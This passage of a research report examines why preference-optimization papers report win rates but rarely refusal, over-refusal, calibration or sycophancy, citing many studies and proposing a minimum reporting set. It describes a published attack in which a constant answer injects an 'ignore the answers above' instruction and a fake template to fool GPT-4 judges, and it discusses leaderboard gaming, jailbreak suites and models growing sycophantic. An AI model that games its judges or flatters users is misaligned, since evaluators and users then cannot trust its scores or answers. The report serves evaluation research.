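These few papers count against the simplest leaderboard explanation, that authors follow the current ranking. They fit better with authors copying their tests from earlier papers, as POET did from SimPO. But the sample is small and hand-picked, and some of the 2025 projects may have begun before the revision. A proper check would compare all method papers from 2023 to 2026 that reuse SimPO's setup with all those that don't. If copying is the main cause, TruthfulQA should become less common only in the papers that don't reuse that setup.

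Even then, the comparison would explain only why papers keep reporting one test, not why they omit calibration and refusal tests, which neither version of the leaderboard included.

The continued use of TruthfulQA also offers limited reassurance, because its scores may not reflect honesty. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on a dataset of only coding examples, its TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8 to 56.2, compared with 50.3 after training on UltraFeedback. It is hard to see how preferences about code could make a model more honest. The coding data also lowered the model's score on ARC, a test of school science, from 55.0 to 45.1. The same data raised a Qwen model's TruthfulQA score by only half a point, so the effect isn't consistent across models.

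### Does a built-in safety score get reported?

RewardBench, a common test for reward models, has a safety category, so anyone who runs the full benchmark gets a safety score even if they didn't plan to measure safety. If leaderboards determine what researchers report, papers about reward models should include safety scores much more often than papers about DPO variants.

Ivison and colleagues' paper fits this prediction, since it reports RewardBench's safety category for their reward models. But they also ran separate safety tests on their chat models, so they would probably have reported a safety result without RewardBench. We therefore can't tell from their paper whether they reported safety because of the benchmark or because they were already interested in it.

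No one appears to have published a count of how often reward-model papers report the safety category. Even if they report safety much more often than preference optimization papers do, leaderboards may not be the reason, since people who build reward models may work more closely with developers who need safe products. A reward model's safety score also measures only how it ranks two supplied answers, not how often a chat model trained with it refuses.

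TruthfulQA is better evidence that bundling a test with others gets it reported, because the method papers that report it adopted it as part of a set of capability tests. The maintainer of a popular evaluation package could find out whether papers would report refusal too by adding a short test of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

### A top score for a constant answer

A high rank is a weak reason to trust a model, because a model can get one without answering the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* by entering "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the prompt.

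Their first attempts consisted only of self-praise, such as a statement that the response met every criterion. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, gave these a win rate below 1%. Their successful attempt imitated the template of the judge's prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, that prompt contains the user's instruction followed by two answers, labelled "m" and "M". The constant answer exploited this layout in three steps.

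1. It told the judge to ignore the answers above.
2. It supplied a fake instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty answers with the same labels.
3. The judge, finding two identical answers, fell back on its tendency to prefer the first, which carried the null model's label.

The trick also worked when the benchmark swapped the order of the two real answers. Zheng and colleagues then improved it by adding a string of meaningless text. They found the string by random search using prompts from UltraFeedback, so they did not need to see the benchmarks' own questions.

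| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Constant answer | Constant answer with tuned string |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The length correction made the problem worse on AlpacaEval 2. Both versions of the constant answer were short, so the correction raised their win rates, by 17.3 points without the tuned string and 9.6 points with it.

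This is a proof of concept and doesn't suggest that any method paper cheated. Anyone who read the outputs would notice the problem at once. A model that refused every request would do just as well on a safety test that lacked harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. Ordinary method papers are more likely to report undeserved gains because judges give higher scores to bold type and long answers.

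Zheng and colleagues give "promotional benefits" as the reason someone might want to cheat. The paper doesn't test whether a high win rate helps to publicise a model, though few people would dispute that it does.

### Choosing the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, relies on human voters, who would reject a constant answer immediately. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model there and publish the score of only one. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

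Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution with standard error $s$, the expected gain from choosing the best of $N$ equal versions is

$$\text{gain} = c_N \, s, \qquad c_2 \approx 0.56, \quad c_{10} \approx 1.54, \quad c_{50} \approx 2.25.$$

Singh and colleagues tested how much luck affects scores by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, so the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points above the model's true rating on average, and the best of ten about 17 points above it.

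In its response to the paper, Arena correctly objects that the difference is ordinary noise, since the two intervals overlap. But a company exploits such noise when it publishes only its best score.

A more serious dispute is over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. In their summary, they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but in their main text they report about 50 points from twenty. Arena replies that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in.

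By the formula above, Arena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is reasonable for a score based on thousands of votes. A 50-point gain from twenty versions would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone is unlikely to produce that much variation, so the versions would have to differ in how much voters liked them. Arena's estimate is therefore the better guide to the effect of luck, while the simulation may be closer to what a company can gain by testing versions that really differ.

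Arena sees the second kind of gain as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is fair if the version voters prefer is also the best in other respects, but it may not be. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that users had liked in a trial.

Meta not only chose among versions but also trained one for votes, according to the ranking's operators. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena team said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The team then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

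Singh and colleagues also tested how much a model gains from training on Arena conversations. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, keeping the amount of training fixed, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed list of 500 prompts, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about human votes. That makes the result more relevant to preference optimization papers, many of which report Arena-Hard. A method trained on data that resembles the benchmark's prompts could look much better than one trained on other data. Some of that gain may be real skill at answering such prompts, but it doesn't carry over well to other tasks.

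Both sides have a stake in the argument. Several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this.

### The two rankings in 2026

Arena has changed some of its rules, but the April 30, 2026 version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows companies to test several private versions of a model. If a model collected votes before its release, its score now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing, though the official list had 47.

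New votes should remove most of the gain from luck, but not the gain from picking the version people like best, since the ranking is meant to measure what people like.

Small gains can still change a model's rank near the top. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the ranking, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points for November 16 to 22. The third-place model had 1513 points and the seventh had 1503, so a gain of 11 points, Arena's own estimate, would move a model from seventh to third. The report cautions that differences within the margin of error count as ties and that the ranking reflects voters' preferences, not an absolute test of ability.

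AlpacaEval's repository had received no updates since August 9, 2025 when OpenTrain, a website that catalogues AI papers and code, checked it about a year later. OpenTrain's list of papers that use the benchmark runs to at least March 2026 and includes *Elo-Evolve* and *TARo*. The list suggests that researchers keep using a benchmark after its maintainers have largely stopped working on it, though it doesn't show how much weight each paper gives to AlpacaEval.

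The documentation for tatsu-lab's *AlpacaEval* warns users that the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause and that its judges may favour style over factual accuracy. Tatsu-lab never offered it as a replacement for a safety or honesty test.

### Reviewers and conference rules

Conferences could require these tests, but their rules require less. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the SimPO paper, has authors fill in a checklist on whether they discuss limitations and broader impacts, and whether they describe safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" or "not applicable" with an explanation, and no item requires a refusal rate or a calibration error. Meng and colleagues admit that SimPO doesn't explicitly consider safety or honesty, which is a good answer to the question about limitations but required no measurement.

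Individual reviewers can ask for results that a paper doesn't report. Many reviews of NeurIPS and ICLR papers are public, so anyone could count how often reviewers of preference optimization papers ask for a safety test, and how often they ask for another benchmark or baseline. There appears to be no such count, so the common suspicion that reviewers care only about win rates is untested. Reviewers don't reward only high rankings, since NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticizes the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

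Medicine has gone further with reporting standards. TRIPOD-LLM, a standard for clinical prediction studies that use language models, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) cite it in *Frontier Lag* and propose their own 13-item checklist for papers that evaluate AI models, which they want journal editors and reviewers to enforce. Their checklist mainly covers which model the researchers tested and with what settings. A similar checklist for preference optimization would also have to name the behaviours to measure before and after training.

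### What developers say about their own tests

Companies that release models face different pressures from academics who publish methods, and there is direct testimony about those pressures. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, presented at ICML 2026, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025.

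They scored how much detail each source gave on seven topics, such as bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result and 3 enough detail to understand how the developers got the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and independent ones 2.64.

The real gap between developers' reports and independent sources is probably smaller than the scores indicate, because Reuel and colleagues collected the two differently. They found the independent sources by searching for evaluations of these topics, so nearly every one had something to report. They included developers' reports for every model they selected, even reports with no such evaluation. Still, the developers' low score means that a typical release report gave less than a vague mention of a typical topic.

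The study's seven topics don't include honesty, calibration or refusal, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies report those. The closest topic is sensitive content, which covers hate speech and violence and which developers reported most consistently. Google averaged 2.0 on it, Anthropic 1.33, OpenAI 1.29 and Mistral 0.45.

Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting over time, especially on bias and environmental costs. The quarterly average over all seven topics did fall from 0.69 in early 2024 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, but it recovered to 0.66 in the third quarter, the last they covered, although environmental reporting did not recover.

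The interviews explain some of this. One commercial developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same developer called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. A third interviewee said that sensitive content gets more attention because companies worry about their reputation and already treat toxic output as a business risk.

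These developers described their motives in their own words. Not all the motives were cynical, as interviewees also mentioned a shortage of staff and a lack of good tests for several topics. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations and developers outside Europe and North America are poorly represented.

The leading AI companies publish many evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 in 75 system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany major models, and found that the companies had done 68% of them themselves. A company that sells a chatbot has customers and regulators who will ask whether the chatbot helps with dangerous requests. The inventor of a new loss function usually has no such customers or regulators, which may be why method papers include so few of these tests.

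That explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the researchers' circumstances. Gringras and Salahshoor found, across more than 12,000 papers, that academic papers usually test outdated models, and they said they did not know why researchers had chosen those models. This report should be equally cautious, because a missing refusal score could mean that nobody thought of the test, that a team judged it irrelevant, or that a team ran it and disliked the result. The published paper would omit the score in all three cases, so asking the researchers would be the quickest way to learn the reason.

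## Are there good reasons to leave these outcomes out?

Researchers could offer four reasons for reporting only win rates: safety depends on the training data rather than the method, other papers cover safety, the field has no agreed benchmark, and testing costs too much. The argument about data is the strongest, but it supports testing every method on the same data, which these papers already do for win rates. The lack of an agreed benchmark is a serious obstacle for honesty but a minor one for refusal. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since judging a model's responses on a useful refusal test costs a few dollars.

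### Is safety only a matter of data?

A preference loss trains a model towards the responses preferred in its dataset. If those preferences favour refusing harmful requests, the model should learn to refuse them, but if the dataset contains no such requests, any change in refusal is a side effect of the data. On this view, a refusal score in a paper about a new loss would mostly reflect the UltraFeedback dataset rather than the loss.

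Safety data can have a large effect on safety scores. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Falcon 11B, an open model, that had been fine-tuned on UltraChat. They trained it on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, always using the safer answer as the chosen one, and tested it on ALERT, a collection of about 45,000 harmful prompts. Roughly two-thirds of these prompts contain tricks to get past a model's safeguards. The overall safety score, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, rose from 57.64% to 99.90%.

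Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) provide an even cleaner test in *AutoMixAlign* because they kept the loss fixed and changed the data. They applied DPO to the Zephyr project's SFT model with a different preference dataset each time. A higher ToxiGen score means less hateful text.

| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 8.6 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 17.6 | 36.1 |
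| Chatbot Arena votes | 16.1 | 69.8 |
| CodeUltraFeedback (programming) | 9.9 | 76.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.7 | 100.0 |
| UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, sampled equally | 15.5 | 99.9 |

With the same loss, the ToxiGen score ranged from 36 to 100 depending on the dataset, so the choice of data clearly matters a great deal. Its effect is also hard to predict from the names of the datasets. Preferences about code raised the score by 25 points. Chatbot Arena votes raised it too, by a smaller amount, even though they had made Tülu 2 much less safe in experiments by Ivison and colleagues.

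The UltraFeedback row, which combines a standard starting model with the dataset that most general-purpose papers use, weakens the defence. The AlpacaEval win rate doubled and the ToxiGen score fell by 15.5 points. ToxiGen doesn't test responses to dangerous requests, but anyone who deployed this model would get both changes, whether the loss or the data caused them. A paper that reported only AlpacaEval would show only the improvement.

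Win rates depend on the data too. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the choice of preference dataset changed instruction-following scores by several points, and even the source of the prompts within UltraFeedback affected them. Researchers still report win rates in papers about a loss. They train every method on the same data and compare the results, and they could compare refusal in the same way.

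### Different losses on the same safety data

The Falcon study is good evidence that a model's safety depends on the loss as well as the training data. Alami and colleagues trained eleven versions of Falcon on the same pairs, each with a different loss. Five of them appear below.

| Loss | Safe answers to plain requests | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.4% | 45.6% |
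| ORPO | 66.4% | 33.1% |
| SPPO | 95.1% | 8.2% |
| KTO | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| DPO | 99.3% | 1.0% |
| IPO | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With plain requests, ORPO barely improved on the starting model. The other ten losses all reached at least 95%, which fits the view that good data is usually enough. But SPPO let through about eight times as many attacks as DPO.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a mixture of 9,686 general examples and 10,796 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on general instructions, then trained this SFT model separately with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. They also tried "best of 16", in which the SFT model writes sixteen answers and a reward model picks one.

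Llama-3.1-70B then classified whether each model had answered harmful requests from three sources. Its safety labels matched human annotators' labels 98.4% of the time. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered at a low temperature, so a lower share is better.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (also used in training) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
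| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

ORPO was the weakest of the four trained methods on all three sets. Random variation in the choice of prompts doesn't explain this. ORPO and KTO differ by 7.8 points on BeaverTails, and with 700 prompts the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points.

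The columns also show that testing on prompts from the training source can hide large differences between methods. The four trained methods are within 6 points of each other on PKU-SafeRLHF, the training source, but on DataAdvisor, ORPO answered half of the harmful requests and PPO almost none.

The experiment has several limits. LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023, and its SFT stage included no safety data, so the model had to learn refusal entirely in the preference stage. Janiak and colleagues list one configuration per method, and other settings might change the ranking. They tuned PPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT model after seeing false refusals rise steeply at higher levels of drift. They measured false refusals on ordinary instructions, where the rates were at most 2.2% at the low temperature, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models would handle harmless requests that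 resemble harmful ones.

ORPO may also have been at a disadvantage because both teams applied it to models that had already been through SFT, the stage it is meant to replace. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the supervised term in ORPO's loss caused its poor results. This is plausible, because that term rewards imitating the chosen answer and does not directly make the rejected one less likely.

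A third result makes it less likely that ORPO's low safety score was due to one team's poor tuning. When Feuer and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback with five methods, ORPO also had the lowest safety score. Safety probably varies more with the data than with the loss, but these differences between losses are larger than many of the win-rate gains used to justify a new paper.

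### Can safety papers cover the gap?

One argument for leaving safety outcomes to papers on safety methods is that specialists should be better at testing safety than a team whose expertise is in loss functions. Such a team might choose an easy set of requests, find that every method scores 99%, and give readers false reassurance.

Those papers do test the popular methods. In the Falcon study, for example, Alami and colleagues tested DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SPPO. But they trained every version on safety data, as did the researchers in the other safety method papers discussed earlier. Their results show whether a loss can teach a model to refuse, but not whether a model still refuses after training for general quality.

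Papers that focus on safety also leave out outcomes. Alami and colleagues report no win rate and no over-refusal test, and a model that declined every request would get a perfect score on ALERT. Most of their versions scored close to the starting model on IFEval, a capability test that uses harmless instructions, which suggests that they weren't declining everything. The exception was IPO, the safest version on plain requests, whose IFEval score fell from 38.7% to 27.4%.

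The drop in instruction-following matters more than the loss of mathematical ability that Alami and colleagues emphasise, but readers have to find it in the results table. The starting model scored only 1.2% on the mathematics test, so its score could barely fall.

Better safety papers can't fix the problem of timing, because they can only include methods that already exist. SimPO appeared in 2024, and neither the Falcon study nor the comparison by Janiak and colleagues included it. The team that proposes a loss already has the trained models and can test them before anyone else adopts the method.

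Some researchers, including Ivison and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and now Corrado and colleagues, have measured how general-purpose training affects safety. They mostly used DPO. Their results are a good reason to expect side effects from newer losses, but they can't show how large those will be.

### Does the lack of an agreed benchmark matter?

A team that wants to test refusal has to choose among AdvBench, SORRY-Bench, XSTest, BeaverTails, ALERT and many others, and the choice can determine the result. For example, in *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained a family of open chat models in three stages (SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers) and ran six safety tests after each stage. The table shows the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, where higher is better.

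| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful and harmless prompts | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

DPO changed the WildGuardTest score by 0.3 points and the Do-Anything-Now score by 18.6. Do-Anything-Now puts harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. A team that ran only one of these tests could honestly report either no change or a serious loss, depending on which it chose. A team could also run several tests and publish only the most flattering result.

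These are good reasons to run more than one kind of test and to name the tests in advance, but they don't justify running none. A method paper mainly compares methods, which requires only that the team use the same prompts and the same judge for every model. Win rates aren't comparable across papers either, since teams use different judges, but papers still report them.

Even when papers use the same benchmark, their scores may not be comparable. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 51.9% of these the scores differed by more than 5%. One likely reason is that settings vary and often go unrecorded. In their database, 96.5% of results lack at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature or maximum answer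 length. The real figure could be lower, because some of these settings may appear in a paper's appendix but not in the database.

Some developers have in practice agreed on a set of tests for refusal. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a later family of open models whose developers reused the Tülu 3 tests, including the safety ones, and XSTest appears in several of the studies discussed earlier. But developers won't necessarily use available tests on every model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a more recent model in the OLMo family, acknowledges that its developers have not considered what the new architecture means for safety.

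The case for leaving out honesty is much stronger. Of the twelve scores in Lambert and colleagues' main table, only TruthfulQA comes close to measuring it. They had to drop that score for their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, because their software couldn't compute the probabilities the test requires. No standard test measures whether a model admits ignorance or keeps to its best estimate under pressure. Calibration is easier to measure, since expected calibration error has a standard definition and works with any set of questions that have known answers.

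### What would 900 more prompts cost?

The three win-rate benchmarks in the SimPO paper contain 1,385 prompts. Adding 450 harmful requests and 450 harmless requests that resemble them would raise the total to 2,285, an increase of 65%.

If a model refuses 75% of the harmful requests, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{450}} \approx 0.040,$$

or 4 points. For the difference between two independent runs with similar refusal rates, the margin is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 5.7 points.

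Such a test would easily detect the worst cases found so far, the falls of 26 to 41 points that Razin et al. and Lu et al. measured. It couldn't confirm a lead of half a point, like AAO's over DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and it could miss changes of 5 to 8 points. A true difference of 5.7 points would give a significant result only about half the time, and the difference would have to be about 8 points to raise that to 80%.

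Using the same prompts for both models makes the test more sensitive. In an invented example, a model refuses 338 of 450 harmful requests before training and 316 afterwards, a fall of 4.9 points. The formula for independent runs can't distinguish this from chance. But suppose the team checks each prompt and finds that 40 went from refusal to compliance and 18 went the other way. The margin of error for the change is then

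$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{58 - 22^2/450}}{450} \approx 0.033,$$

or 3.3 points, so the fall is significant. Here 58 is the number of prompts whose outcome changed and 22 is the net change. This analysis needs no extra prompts.

The test is also more precise when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a model wrongly declines 5% of the lookalikes, the margin of error is 2 points for one model and 2.8 points for the difference between two independent runs.

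The judging can be free apart from computing time. Lambert and colleagues used WildGuard, an open classifier that labels an answer as a refusal or as compliance. For a commercial judge, suppose that each verdict requires the judge to read 1,000 tokens and write 50, and that the price is 2.50 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million written. The cost in dollars for one model is

$$900 \times \frac{1{,}000 \times 2.50 + 50 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2.70.$$

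Meng and colleagues compared nine methods on four starting models. Judging all 40 models, including the starting models, would cost 108 dollars. With a judge ten times as expensive, it would still cost only 1,080 dollars.

Writing the answers also takes little time. If each answer has 300 tokens and the team's hardware produces 2,000 tokens a second, a model can write all 900 in a little over two minutes. By comparison, Li and colleagues, who proposed AAO, took 78 minutes to train Mistral-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback.

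Staff time is probably the largest expense. Someone has to choose the prompts, check a sample of the judge's verdicts and read the worst failures, which could take a day or two. Fixing a bad result can also be expensive because it may require new data and repeated training. But a team can report a drop in refusals without fixing it, just as Meng and colleagues reported SimPO's drop in mathematics performance.

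### What fuller reporting looks like

The Tülu 3 report is the best available example of safety reporting. Lambert and colleagues tested the same checkpoints for safety as for everything else, including the model before preference training. Their results show that the 8-billion-parameter model was safer before DPO. A reader who saw only the final safety scores would miss this drop, because the finished model still scored 85.5, well ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 75.2.

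Tülu 3 also reports win rates for each training stage of its largest model. DPO raised that model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.4% to 49.8% and lowered its average safety score from 87.7 to 85.5. Many developers would accept that trade-off, and they can judge it because the report gives both results.

Lambert and colleagues measured safety even in smaller experiments. They compared five LLM judges as labellers of training data and reported a safety score for each resulting model. The scores ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8, so the choice of judge made little difference to safety. A paper with a single main experiment could surely report safety scores too.

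However, measuring safety doesn't guarantee that it will influence the outcome. The team chose its preference data mainly by the average of twelve test scores. The 5.9-point drop in safety after DPO lowers that average by only about half a point, which a modest gain on other tests can offset. A minimum acceptable safety score would have prevented this trade-off.

Corrado and colleagues deal with the same problem during training. AutoMixAlign first trains a specialist model on each dataset, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It then trains a general model and compares its loss on each example with the specialist's:

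$$\text{excess loss} = \max\big(\ell_{\text{general}} - \ell_{\text{specialist}},\, 0\big)$$

AutoMixAlign gives more weight to the task with the larger average excess loss, so training concentrates on the task where the general model is furthest behind. When Corrado and colleagues simply merged UltraFeedback with PKU-SafeRLHF, the ToxiGen score reached 99.99 but the win rate fell to 6.9%, below the SFT model's 8.6%. One version of AutoMixAlign matched that ToxiGen score with a win rate of 16.9%.

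Sampling equally from the two datasets worked nearly as well, at 15.5% and 99.93, and doesn't need the specialist models, which double the number of training steps. The team could see the conflict, and find a way to avoid most of it with little extra computation, because it measured both outcomes on the same models. Its tables still lack an over-refusal test, so some of the perfect ToxiGen scores may come from models that are too cautious.

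Neither report covers honesty well, and this matters because safety prompts don't necessarily prevent other problems, such as sycophancy. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer reasoning model whose preference data includes 927 safety prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset that teaches models when not to comply. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not bring it back down.

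The data for that DPO stage included 125,000 preference pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. Training only on these pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that GPT had judged. The pairing rule doesn't involve agreement with users, so a developer inspecting the data would have had little reason to expect this problem, but testing the model before and after DPO was enough to find it.

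### A minimum reporting set

These examples suggest a short list of results that a general-purpose method paper could report alongside its win rates.

| Result to report | Reason | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All scores for the same checkpoints, including the starting model | Separate models can hide a conflict, and a missing starting model can hide a loss | None |
| Refusal of harmful requests, with plain requests and jailbreaks shown separately | DPO barely affected some of the Tülu 3 safety tests and sharply lowered others | 450 |
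| Refusal of harmless lookalikes, as a separate figure | A model can score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything | 450 |
| Calibration error, and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | The two can move in opposite directions | None, if the paper already includes a suitable exam |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer, compared with the model's answer to a neutral question | It more than doubled in Olmo-3-7B | About 400 |
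| Temperature, maximum answer length, judge and margins of error | Reuel and colleagues found that most published results lack basic settings | None |

The harmful requests should come from a different source than the training data, because methods differed much more on DataAdvisor than on PKU-SafeRLHF. If a team splits its 450 harmful requests equally between plain ones and jailbreaks, the margin of error for each half rises to about 5.7 points at a 75% refusal rate. The team would need more prompts to detect smaller changes in either half.

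The sycophancy test could use 200 factual questions, each asked once neutrally and once by a user who favours a wrong answer. If the model gave in to the user on 10% of them before training and 20% afterwards, the difference would be about 2.8 standard errors, which is large enough to detect. The list still lacks a test of whether the model admits ignorance. Adding unanswerable questions would help, but researchers would first have to agree on what counts as admitting ignorance.

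Once teams report these scores, they will be tempted to tune for them. Lambert and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside tests they didn't look at during development, but safety was the only skill without one. A team could do this for safety on a small scale by using one set of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes to choose its training settings, then publishing the scores from another set.
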